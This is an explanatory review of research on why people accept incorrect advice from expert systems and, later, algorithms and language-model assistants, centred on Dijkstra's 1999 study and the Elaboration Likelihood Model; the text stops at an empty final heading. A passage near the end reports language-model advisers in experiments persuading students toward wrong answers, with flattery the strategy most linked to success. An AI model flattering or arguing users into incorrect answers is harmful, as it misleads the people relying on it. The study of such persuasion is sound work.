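# Why users accept incorrect advice from expert systems: effort, recall and agreement

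## Expert systems, incorrect advice and the study of persuasion

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human experts. Early examples from the 1970s include MYCIN, which recommended drugs for infections, and Prospector, which advised on mineral exploration. In the 1980s researchers and lawyers tried to build expert systems for law. Expert systems are one kind of decision aid, a term for any system that advises a person who makes the final decision. That person therefore has a chance to catch incorrect advice, but often misses it.

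In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), Jaap Dijkstra reported that people who always agreed with the incorrect advice experienced less mental effort and recalled less than people who disagreed at least once. He used the psychology of persuasion to explain this. He had already described the expert system as a "persuasive communicator" in the subtitle of his doctoral thesis, *On the use of the computerised decision aids* (1998).

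### How an expert system arrives at its advice

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a typical session with an expert system. The user starts the session, and the program controls which facts the user enters and then displays a conclusion. The user may request an explanation before accepting or overriding the conclusion.

An expert system usually stores its knowledge as production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". *The rise and fall of the legal expert system* (Leith, 2010) gives an example from a project at Imperial College London that rewrote the British Nationality Act as a program. The rule is roughly that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect and had a parent who was a British citizen at the time of the birth. The program compares the facts with the conditions, and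 the conclusion of one rule can serve as a condition in another. The explanation is often just a trace, which is a list of the rules that led to the result.

Here is an invented example with three rules about shopping:

1. If the buyer ordered the goods online, then the sale is a distance sale.
2. If the sale is a distance sale and the buyer gave notice within 14 days of delivery, then the buyer may cancel.
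3. If the buyer may cancel, then the seller must refund the price.

A woman orders curtains online. Five days after delivery, she writes to the seller that she does not want them. The user enters these facts, and the program concludes that the seller must refund the price. Its explanation cites all three rules: she ordered online, so this is a distance sale; she wrote within 14 days, so she may cancel; and because she may cancel, the seller must refund her.

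Now suppose the statute behind the rules has an exception for goods made to the buyer's measurements, the seller cut these curtains to fit her windows, and whoever wrote the rules forgot the exception. The advice is wrong, but nothing on the screen shows it. Each rule is correct apart from the missing exception, and each step follows from the one before. The program never requested the measurements because no rule has a condition about them. A trace can list only the rules the program used, so even a user who reads it carefully may find nothing wrong. To catch the error, she must already know about the exception or be in the habit of checking the statute.

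Leith, a critic of the field since the early 1980s and so not a neutral source, thinks its problems came from this picture of law as a core of rules. By his account, the law was much harder to formalise than the builders had expected, few of the systems reached real users, and by 2000 most researchers had replaced the name "legal expert system" with the more modest "decision support system". Rule-based systems remained in use after the name was dropped. Timmer and Rietveld (2019) surveyed them in Dutch legal practice and still saw both gains in efficiency and risks to people's rights.

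### Why researchers give people wrong advice

Designers in the 1980s mostly judged an expert system by how often its conclusions were correct. Woods objected that this left users to filter out the bad conclusions without support, and that very little was known about how well people do this.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* argues that a person working with an aid can do worse than the same person alone, even when the aid by itself would far outperform that person. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes an experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms. Correct advice raised the physicians' accuracy, while incorrect advice lowered it far below the level they reached without help.

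To study the filtering, researchers deliberately give people incorrect advice, because correct advice reveals little about whether users check it. Suppose two users each receive correct advice on ten cases. If one accepts all ten conclusions after checking them against the statute and the other accepts them unread, their records are identical. When the advice is wrong, their records can differ, because only the user who checks has a chance of finding the flaw.

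The method also has limits. A third user, who dislikes computers and rejects whatever they produce, would look like an excellent checker in an experiment where all the advice is wrong. Woods mentions a way to model this, borrowed from signal detection, that distinguishes between how well a person tells correct from incorrect conclusions and how much evidence the person wants before accepting one. Researchers can estimate the two separately only if they give users a mixture of correct and incorrect advice. Agreement is also ambiguous, because a person who accepts the refund advice may have skipped the explanation, or may have studied all three rules and not known about the exception. To distinguish these cases, researchers also measure effort and memory.

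### Trust, reliance and automation bias

People who follow wrong advice may have trusted it too much, but trust is an attitude, and the researcher has observed only their behaviour.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an adviser or other agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, a solicitor might trust the refund program completely but answer from memory because a client is on the telephone and wants an answer immediately. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. Woods warned that users may stop overriding a machine, whatever the circumstances, if the consequences of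 a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

The two also come apart in data. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with an assistant whose number of errors the researchers varied. Players who said they were more familiar with this kind of task reported more trust in the assistant and followed its advice less. A questionnaire on trust would have ranked these players in the wrong order if its purpose was to predict who would go along. (Some researchers use the word "trust" for the willingness to act. *Trust Us* connects the two usages by treating that willingness as the attitude weighed against the perceived risk.)

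Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. This tendency might explain many cases of overreliance, but a single case is poor evidence of it. The literature does not always separate the two terms. For example, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the bias produces errors of commission, where people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where they miss something because the system did not flag it. The review reports the bias in experts as well as novices and concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

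### Two routes to persuasion

None of this explains why a person accepts a particular piece of advice. Dijkstra turned for an explanation to the Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM), a theory that social psychologists developed to account for conflicting findings on persuasion. Expert speakers were more persuasive than laymen in some experiments, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposed that the effect of expertise depends on how much the audience thinks about the arguments.

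A person elaborates an argument by relating it to other things she knows about the issue and judging its merits in that light. How far she does so depends on her motivation and ability, and she needs both. Motivation rises when the outcome affects her or when she feels responsible for it. Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, distraction and how comprehensible the message is. A highly motivated reader who lacks the knowledge may have to fall back on simple cues. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that people with little relevant information in memory appeared to rely more on external cues.

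On the central route, people are persuaded by studying the content of the message. On the peripheral route, they study the content little and are persuaded by a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo treat the routes as two ends of a continuum, and most real cases presumably fall somewhere between them.

With an expert system, the obvious cue is the computer itself. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 subjects thought expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. A user who believes this has a reason to accept the refund advice before she reaches rule 1. Her belief does not determine whether she reads on, because under the ELM the same feature of a message can act as a cue, serve as an argument, or change how much people think.

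The two routes imply different results for weak arguments, effort and memory. In a well-known test of weak arguments, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*) showed 160 students a booklet of advertisements that included one for an invented disposable razor. Half of the students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that the brand would soon be test-marketed in their own city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that the razor would be tested only on the East Coast. The razor advertisement gave either strong arguments (twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor) or weak ones (it floats), and its endorsers were either sports stars or unknown citizens of Bakersfield, California.

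Students then rated the razor from −4 to +4. Among those who expected a razor, strong arguments raised the average rating by about 3.1 points over weak ones, and the sports stars made no significant difference. Among those who expected toothpaste, strong arguments raised it by about 0.9 points and the stars by about 1.1. So the content had far more effect on people with a stake in the product, though it also influenced the others. If the model applies to legal advice, users on the central route should be more likely to reject advice with a visible flaw, and users on the peripheral route should accept good and bad advice at more similar rates.

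Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people are told to think about it. O'Keefe objected that this definition makes it nearly a tautology to say that thoughtful people prefer strong arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) partly answers this objection. Two judges assessed 18 of the original arguments with an independent list of critical questions, and 25% of the answers for the weak arguments counted against them, compared with 3% for the strong ones. Research with incorrect legal advice can avoid the circularity more simply, because the statute determines whether the advice is wrong, whatever readers think of it.

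Another finding in that literature suggests that careful reading may not expose bad advice. When Areni and Lutz had people rate the same arguments, the raters noticed when a claimed benefit was undesirable but not when the evidence failed to support the claim. A missing exception is a fault of the second kind, which is harder to notice. This finding is consistent with Petty and Cacioppo's account, in which a person who takes the central route tries to find the truth but may miss it.

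According to the ELM, people who take the central route do more cognitive work. The opinions they form should last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better, because they have tied the arguments to what they already knew. The use of recall questions depends on the further assumption that they also remember the arguments themselves, which is plausible but goes beyond the ELM's claim.

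Not all psychologists have accepted the division into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) praised what such models had achieved but argued that a single process could account for both kinds of persuasion. If they are right, the fact that advice came from an expert system is evidence like any other, which a person can weigh well or badly.

### Measuring effort and recall

Researchers usually measure mental effort by asking people, after the task, to mark on a scale how hard they worked. This is easy and does not interrupt them, but it measures effort of every kind, while the ELM is about elaboration. Petty and Cacioppo warn against equating the two. They imagine a text with distracting labels scattered through it, which takes more effort to read and leaves the reader less able to judge the arguments. They also describe an unprepared student who works out test answers from the pattern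 of earlier ones ("c" has come up twice, so try "b"). She may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject. Similarly, a user could report high effort on the curtain case because she could not understand the legal vocabulary.

To measure recall, researchers ask people questions about the material from memory and count the correct answers. But people can remember an argument without weighing it. In the razor experiment, students could reproduce an average of only 1.75 of the five arguments. Those who expected a razor recalled no more than the others, even though their opinions depended much more on the quality of the arguments. Recall was also unrelated to what students thought of the product. These results call for some caution, because students took the memory test after reading a booklet of 12 advertisements, and such low scores leave little room for differences to show. Still, a user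 may remember that the limit was 14 days and that the buyer wrote on the fifth without ever having considered whether the rule applied to made-to-measure curtains.

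## The experiments with legal cases and incorrect advice

In his 1999 experiment with legal cases, Dijkstra compared 36 participants who always agreed with the incorrect advice to 35 who disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, recalled less, and rated the cases as easier.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these results but no averages or significance tests, so the gap in recall could be half a question or five. It also doesn't describe the participants, the number of cases, the effort scale or how Dijkstra made the advice wrong.

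### What the split between 36 and 35 can show

Participants followed incorrect advice in at least half of the decisions where they received it, and possibly in far more, because the 35 include anyone who rejected it even once. Suppose, for illustration, that every participant received incorrect advice on five cases. If the 35 rejected all of it, participants followed it in 51% of these decisions. If each of the 35 rejected it only once, the figure is 90%. The lower figure holds for any number of cases, as long as every participant had the same number.

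The split also doesn't establish that there were two kinds of user. If all 71 people had been alike, each with an 87% chance of accepting any given piece of advice, about half would still have accepted the advice in all five cases (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5), and only chance would have kept the rest out of the "always agreed" group. But chance of that sort wouldn't make one group work harder or remember more than the other, so if the differences Dijkstra reports are reliable, something else separated the groups.

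Chance probably still put some people in the wrong group. A user who skimmed everything might have rejected one conclusion on a whim, while a careful user might have studied every case and missed every flaw. Such mistakes usually shrink the difference between two groups, so the real difference between skimmers and careful readers may have been larger than the one Dijkstra measured, which counts in his favour. A more serious problem is that he grouped people by their own answers instead of assigning them to groups.

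Dijkstra also investigated which factors make users more or less likely to agree with the advice, but the abstract doesn't name them. Motivation and prior knowledge are guesses based on the ELM, and he may have tested other factors. Knowing which he tested would be useful because a factor that an experimenter assigns at random can provide evidence about causes. For example, if he had told a random half of the participants that they would have to defend their answers, and that half had agreed less often, the instruction would be the likely reason. The comparison between the 36 and the 35 can't support that kind of conclusion.

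### Dijkstra's other work on legal advice

The 1999 article belongs to a line of work that includes an earlier study of lawyers, usually cited as *How to fool a lawyer* (1995), and Dijkstra's 137-page doctoral thesis (1998). *Legal knowledge-based systems: the blind leading the sheep?* followed in 2001.

A study of practising lawyers would matter a good deal here because lawyers should know enough law to notice a missing exception. If they accept incorrect advice anyway, ignorance of the law becomes a less convincing explanation. To judge how strong the 1995 study's evidence is, we would need to know how many lawyers took part, what the system and any human adviser told them, and how many of them followed the wrong advice. These details are hard to find, as they are for the 2001 publication. The titles of both make Dijkstra's view fairly clear, but they don't give the results.

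These four works may not be separate confirmations. The thesis appeared only a year before the article and could well contain the same experiment, and the 2001 publication may discuss earlier data. Until it is clear which experiments are distinct, the 1999 comparison is best treated as a single result from one group of 71 people.

### What Dijkstra measured and what he inferred

Dijkstra concluded that the participants who agreed "hardly studied the advice but just trusted the expert system". This conclusion requires two inferences beyond what he measured, and the first is much safer than the second.

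The first step in the argument is to infer little study from low effort and low recall. Either measure alone would be weak evidence, because a quick and competent reader might report little effort, and a person with a poor memory might score badly after careful reading. Together they are more persuasive, because the quick reader should still remember a fair amount, and the forgetful one has no obvious reason to report less effort. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that many of the 36 read superficially.

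It is less clear what they read superficially, and the answer depends on the recall questions. In the curtain case, "How many days after delivery did she write to the seller?" would test memory of the facts, while "Why did the program treat this as a distance sale?" would test memory of the advice. A user who studied the program's three rules closely but paid little attention to the story could fail the first question. Only poor recall of the advice would directly support Dijkstra's claim, and the abstract does not specify which kind of question he asked.

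The ease ratings give only limited support to the idea that people didn't look for a difficulty because they saw none, since the presentation of the advice can also change how easy a case seems. In their 1998 experiment, Dijkstra and colleagues found that people thought a problem easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as production rules. A participant could therefore find a case easy because the rules made it look orderly, whether or not she had read them carefully.

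The second step, from little study to trust, has weaker evidence because the abstract reports no measure of trust. Dijkstra observed reliance, measured effort and recall, and used the theory to attribute trust to the participants. A participant who wanted to finish quickly, or who thought little depended on the answer, could have accepted the advice unread without any particular faith in the computer, and would have looked the same as a trusting user on all three measures.

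A more direct method is to record whether people check the advice. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of software that helps to select job applicants, also starts from the ELM, but it treats less checking by users as a sign of stronger automation bias. A person can open a document without taking it in, but a record of what participants opened, and for how long, would still have been much better evidence of whether Dijkstra's 36 had studied the advice.

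Later writers sometimes treat the inference as if it had been measured. Emmen's student thesis cites the 1999 article, among others, for the claim that users tend to follow an expert system's advice "without questioning". Nobody observed a lack of questioning in that experiment, and its results don't support the phrase as a description of users in general, because 35 of the 71 participants rejected the advice at least once.

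## The view that users trust the source and do not study the advice

Dijkstra used the ELM to explain why the 36 people who always agreed reported less effort and recalled less. In the model's terms, they took the peripheral route, and their cue was that the advice came from an expert system. The 1999 study did not measure trust, so its results can't confirm this explanation, but other researchers have tested parts of it separately.

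### From the label to acceptance

In its strongest form, this explanation holds that users trust the program before they read its advice. Suppose a user enters the curtain case into the refund program. She thinks of computers as objective, and believes that the program gains nothing whether or not the seller pays and that it applies the same rules to every buyer. She therefore expects a correct conclusion, and the case seems easy because she considers it solved. Working through three rules seems a waste of time, so she accepts the refund. If a researcher later asks her why the program treated the order as a distance sale, she can't answer, because she never took in the first rule.

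This account is attractive because a single belief about computers explains everything Dijkstra reported: the agreement with wrong advice, the low effort, the easy cases and the poor recall. It also fits a familiar pattern in persuasion. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe describes a "credibility heuristic", a rule of thumb that one can trust what credible sources say. He adds that people don't usually put such rules into words. This helps Dijkstra, because a participant could have followed the rule without consciously thinking that computers are objective.

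However, Dijkstra's account requires the cue to come first and reduce thinking, which is not how it works in most ELM experiments. In the work O'Keefe reviews, people who already have little reason to think about a topic give more weight to the speaker's credibility. The razor experiment had this structure too, since the sports stars influenced the students who expected toothpaste and had no stake in razors. The ELM permits Dijkstra's order, but the difference matters because a participant who was bored from the start might have followed a solicitor's memo just as readily, in which case her agreement had nothing to do with the computer.

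Users may also trust a program and study its advice. According to the ELM, cues lose influence as people think more. But O'Keefe notes that in Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a close relative of the ELM, a cue and careful thought can influence a person at the same time. A user could be confident that the program is right and still read its rules, perhaps because she has to explain the result to a client. If Chaiken's model is correct, trust alone doesn't explain why the 36 remembered so little.

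A researcher could test the explanation by giving the same incorrect advice to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that it came from an expert system and the other that it came from a lawyer. If Dijkstra is right, the expert-system group should accept the advice more often, report less effort and recall less. If people instead agree because the advice matches what they already believed about the law, the label should make no difference, since random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of beliefs.

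Dijkstra's explanation is harder to distinguish from the view that users reasonably save effort, because a user who thinks computers make fewer mistakes has good reason to check them less. To separate the two explanations, the researcher should also tell both groups that their advisers are equally accurate. Users who are reasonably saving effort should then treat the two advisers alike, but users who defer to computers as such should still accept more advice from the computer.

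### Whether the explanation can be wrong

An explanation built on the ELM may be impossible to disprove by experiment because, as O'Keefe objected, the model defines strong arguments by how readers react to them. In a passage that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* quotes, he argued that if strong and weak arguments had the same effect on careful readers, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the arguments badly or had failed to make people read carefully, not that the model was wrong.

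If a researcher treats accepting incorrect advice as the sign of the peripheral route and rejecting it as the sign of the central route, every possible result fits the theory.

O'Keefe did not think his objection was fatal. In his view, the most plausible hypothesis was that the "strong" arguments really were better, because they differed from the weak ones in features such as the relevance of the evidence and the apparent self-interest of the people cited. Researchers only lacked a standard that didn't depend on how readers reacted. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* applied such a standard to the old arguments, and it also describes new weak arguments with known faults. For example, one text claimed that an oral examination had raised average grades by 34%, and its weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The tutorials might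 explain the better grades, and this is a fault whether or not any reader notices it. (Reactions in pilot tests still influenced the final wording, so the procedure was not fully independent of readers.)

Dijkstra partly avoided circularity by measuring effort and recall separately from agreement. If the 36 had reported more effort than the others, that would have counted against his explanation. A defender might still have replied that these participants tried hard but knew too little law, since the ELM requires ability as well as motivation. A researcher would have to test people's legal knowledge before showing them any advice to rule out that reply.

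### What people expect of a computer

The most direct evidence that the label matters comes from the 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues. Subjects thought expert systems more objective and rational even though the argumentation was the same, so better arguments can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that users hold the belief the explanation starts from.

The study is weaker evidence about how people act on that belief. The abstract reports how subjects rated the advisers and the problem, and concludes only that such beliefs "can influence expert system use". *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes the result more strongly, saying that people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem if they believed it came from an expert system rather than a person. It adds, again citing Dijkstra, that this preference persisted after people had seen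 the algorithm err. If this refers to the 1999 experiment, it is a generous reading, because participants who never noticed that the advice was wrong did not see the system err.

Objectivity is only part of what makes an adviser credible. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, a review written as the internet was becoming popular, divides credibility into trustworthiness (being truthful and unbiased) and expertise (being knowledgeable and competent). The studies that had tested the question directly found that people thought computers no more credible than human experts, and sometimes less, although the review lists phrases such as "aura of objectivity" and "scientific mystique" that researchers had used to describe the public's view of computers.

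The review and the 1998 experiment can both be right, because a client may believe both that a program is unbiased and that a good solicitor knows more law. If so, the belief in objectivity that Dijkstra and colleagues found is a poor reason not to check the advice. An objective program wouldn't favour the seller as an adviser might, but it could still miss an exception in the law.

The word "expert" in the label "expert system" may also influence people. In an experiment that the review describes, people found a technology more credible when researchers called it a "specialist" than when they called it a "generalist", although nothing else changed. So a comparison between an "expert system" and a "human adviser" could partly measure the difference between an expert and someone of unstated ability. Comparing the system with a human expert would be fairer.

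The other 1998 result, on how easy a problem seemed, is relevant to the next step in the explanation, that users feel less need to study the advice. According to the abstract, the combination of the expert-system label and the production-rule format made problems seem easier. People may expect rules from a computer, so the format may have made the label more convincing. This result is probably the best support for Dijkstra's idea that the source changes how a problem looks before anyone has worked on it. However, people may give a problem just as much attention when it looks easier, and the abstract mentions no measure of how closely subjects read.

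Later work suggests that examples can persuade users just as rules can. *Evaluating XAI* compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a system that helps people with diabetes manage their condition. Both kinds seemed to persuade users to follow the advice even when it was incorrect. The rules slightly improved users' understanding of the system, but neither kind improved their performance compared with no explanation. This fits the idea that people can treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to agree. The experiment does not show that it matters whether advice comes from a computer, because it did not include a human adviser for comparison.

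In *Persuasive expert systems*, Jiang, Klein and Vedder (2000) applied a psychological theory of persuasion to see whether developers could make an expert system more persuasive. Naive users' acceptance of the system's solution was related to their confidence in the source of the expertise, their confidence in themselves, and the distance between their own opinion and the system's.

Dijkstra would expect the result for confidence in the source, but the other two results fit his view less well. A user whose reaction depends on how far the conclusion is from her own opinion has at least read the conclusion and compared the two. In the curtain case, a user who already thinks that online buyers can return anything may accept the refund advice because it matches her opinion, whatever she thinks of computers. The abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the three effects, so it doesn't show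 which mattered most. The practical conclusion is that developers should attend to all three so that their systems are "in fact persuasive". That is a worrying goal for a system whose advice may be wrong, unless its users also learn when to resist it.

### Whether people follow a computer further than a person

How people act on incorrect advice matters more here than their ratings and attitudes. A well-known aviation study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), reported in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), is evidence of the computer's influence. In a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its incorrect advice to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

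The gap is large, but how well chance could explain it depends on the number of pilots, which the summary does not give. With eight in each group, the result would be six errors against two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. With 40 in each group, chance would be a very poor explanation.

A more basic difficulty is that the study did not compare a computer with a person who gave the same advice. An automated checklist can do part of the diagnosis and recommend an action, whereas a traditional one presumably leaves more of the diagnosis to the pilot. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. The 75% may therefore have followed the automated checklist because it gave them a definite answer. A co-pilot who confidently named the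 wrong engine might have had the same effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two accounts of automation bias that correspond closely to this dispute. In the overtrust account, people follow a system because they believe it is more capable than it is. In the cognitive-heuristic account, they use its output to avoid the work of looking for information, and they need no special belief in computers to do so. Dijkstra's explanation combines the two, with users avoiding the work because they overtrust the system.

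Linda Skitka and her colleagues concluded that when information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter much more than belief in the computer's authority. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one of Skitka's studies, people who thought computers superior at making decisions were only slightly more likely to act on wrong recommendations. In an earlier study, the same kind of belief strongly predicted who would follow a computer against the available information, but all the relevant information was easy to see. The information needed to check legal advice is usually harder to obtain, because the user has to find the right section of the statute and understand it. If the finding applies to legal advice, Dijkstra's participants may have skipped the checking mainly because it was laborious.

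Jovchevski and colleagues also separate people who follow a system without consulting the contrary evidence from people who consult it and follow the system anyway. The clearest case of trust in a computer is a user who reads the statute's exception for made-to-measure goods and still accepts the program's advice about the refund because she assumes the program knows better. She would probably report a good deal of effort and remember the exception well. Dijkstra found the opposite among the 36, so strong trust would not always produce his pattern. His findings suggest that these users never consulted the contrary evidence, and people may fail to consult it for reasons other than trust.

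Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, came much closer to the ideal test. In their first experiment, 605 Dutch citizens played school board members who had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and told the others that consultants had. They told both groups that the score was 95% accurate. They also made the scores and written evaluations conflict, so that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.

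Of the participants with the algorithm, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those with the consultants. About four in five in each group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. If the true rate for the consultants was 11.9%, the 95% confidence interval puts the rate for the algorithm between about 7% and about 18%. The result is therefore compatible with a modest preference for the computer, but not with a gap as large as the one in the engine-fire study.

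In a further experiment with 904 citizens, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no significant difference in how often participants followed algorithmic and human advice. They sometimes gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname, and participants were then more likely to follow the score, whether an algorithm or a person had produced it. In another experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no greater adherence to the algorithm, and the surname made no difference.

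The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to make predictions about people who received childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. That awareness could have hidden a preference for algorithmic advice, so the third experiment is weaker evidence about officials in ordinary times than a study of its size would normally be. The scandal can't explain the results of the first two experiments, which took place before it.

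A defender of Dijkstra could object that this task gave participants very little to study. They had the conflicting evidence side by side in a small table, whereas a user of a legal expert system sees a plausible conclusion and has to look for a reason to doubt it. This is a fair objection to any claim that people don't over-rely on algorithms. It is less effective as a defence of the label, because Skitka and colleagues found that belief in computers made a strong difference when information was easily visible. A better defence is that the researchers told everyone the score was 95% accurate. If people normally treat "computer" as a sign of accuracy, they no longer need that sign once they have a figure. But then their trust in computers is a belief about accuracy that they give up when they have better information, and it starts to look like a reasonable way to save effort.

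Other experiments have found a preference for human advice. *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* describes a study in which participants forecast stock prices, received advice and then adjusted their forecasts. Everyone saw the same advice, but participants who believed it came from a statistical method discounted it much more than those who believed it came from a human expert. The advice improved both groups' forecasts, so the participants who discounted it more lost some of the benefit. Logg and colleagues cite a study by Promberger and Baron in which people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. If people do have a general tendency to defer to computers, it must therefore be weak enough for the task, or the standing of the human adviser, to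 reverse it.

### Language models and human advisers

An expert system of the 1990s displayed a conclusion and a list of rules, but a language model can argue with the user in ordinary language and answer her doubts. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser and then answer those five again. In the experiment that compared advisers, participants followed language models 83% of the time and other people 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased the models' influence more than it increased the human advisers'.

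This result may not show the preference for computers that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc failed to find, because the human advisers and the language models gave different advice. The human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages, and at least one gave mistaken reasoning for a correct answer. The language models may have written more persuasive messages. To isolate the effect of the source, Jones and colleagues would have needed to show some participants the models' messages under a person's name.

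Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the source label separately from the writing style. They wrote advice on eight personal-finance problems in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same across styles. They showed 285 American adults the advice with the matching label, no label or a wrong label.

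Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to moderate, between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations, and most were present even without a label. Correct labels added little, but labelling AI-style advice as the planner's raised ratings of its overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label. Participants also distinguished most clearly between the styles when the advice was labelled "AI". Kapadia and colleagues suggest that this label makes people more vigilant and the expert's label makes them more deferential.

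If they are right, a human professional now comes closer than a computer to being the source that people don't bother to check, a role that Dijkstra's explanation gives to the computer. The evidence is not strong, because Kapadia and colleagues present the comparisons behind this suggestion as descriptive only, and they collected ratings and intentions rather than financial decisions. But the suggestion fits the other results better than a simple preference for computers would. The stock forecasters and the imagined patients favoured human experts over machines, while the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues favoured a machine over other participants. People may respond mainly to how competent they think an adviser is, in which case a computer would benefit only when the alternative seems less competent.

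Another experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to measuring the effect of the label alone. They gave 420 students an assistant that argued for the wrong answer to a question each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students discussed the question with the assistant. Others saw only a line identifying it as a language model and a statement, without reasons, that a certain answer was correct. Of the students who had a conversation, 42% agreed with the assistant, compared with 17% of those who saw only the statement.

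If the source itself persuades people and its reasons hardly matter, as Dijkstra argues, the bare statement should have been nearly as persuasive as the conversation. After the bare statement, 17% of students changed their minds, which is a lot for an unsupported claim that contradicts something a person feels sure of, although some may have changed their minds for other reasons. But most of the assistant's influence came from the conversation, so the students must have paid some attention to what it wrote, and they still accepted its incorrect advice.

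This doesn't mean the students weighed the arguments well. When Jones and colleagues chose questions on which students had little confidence, the assistants were no more persuasive for true answers than for false ones. In an experiment where students never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 89% of them on the last question, compared with 90% for one that had been right each time. Students also relied heavily on the assistants from the beginning and did not rely on them more with experience, so they brought this tendency with them, as Dijkstra would expect.

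Differences between people also give the ELM some support. Those who scored high on need for cognition, a tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking, resisted the assistants best. O'Keefe lists this trait among the main influences on how much people think about a message. The evidence therefore supports Dijkstra's explanation better on careful thought than on the computer. Flattery was the adviser strategy most closely associated with success. It is a cue in the ELM's sense, but it has nothing to do with objectivity, and a system built from production rules has little opportunity to use it.

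## The view that not checking can be reasonable

Checking advice takes effort, and it improves the outcome only if the user can tell good advice from bad. In the curtain case, a user who has never heard of the exception for made-to-measure goods could spend twenty minutes studying the program's three rules and still not know whether its advice is correct. If the program is usually right, she might do better to accept its answer and spend the time on something else. On this view, low effort and poor recall like those of Dijkstra's 36 could result from a sensible decision not to study the advice.

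### Why considering advice can make things worse

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen supported this view with a short calculation in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. She considers the aid's advice and accepts it in half of the cases. When she rejects it, she has to solve the problem in the time left, and her accuracy falls to 40%. Overall she is right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of cases. She would have been right in 60% of cases if she had ignored the aid and 70% if she had always accepted its advice.

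The calculation assumes that the user is just as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. Lehner and colleagues defended this as the natural starting point, arguing that otherwise the weaker problem solver would be outperforming the stronger one before she had even worked on the problem. That doesn't seem to follow, because spotting a mistake is often easier than finding the answer. A user who could never have applied the statute herself may still notice that the program has the wrong delivery date.

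They also considered the objection that reading an expert system's rule trace might teach the user something, even if she rejects the conclusion. They replied that a program could display the same partial analysis without recommending anything, so this benefit doesn't come from the advice.

The result improves if the user can partly tell right advice from wrong. If she accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, her accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than she would do alone but worse than always accepting. Selective acceptance can beat both the user and the aid working alone when the aid is weaker than the user and she is very good at judging its advice. For example, if the aid is right only 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice reaches 68%.

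A user may also know her own limits better than she knows the aid's. Suppose again that the aid is right 70% of the time, and that she can predict with 70% accuracy whether she would solve a given problem. If she works alone whenever she expects to succeed and otherwise accepts the advice without evaluating it, she is right in 74% of cases, which is more often than the aid. This assumes that the prediction takes no time.

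### A worked example with two answers

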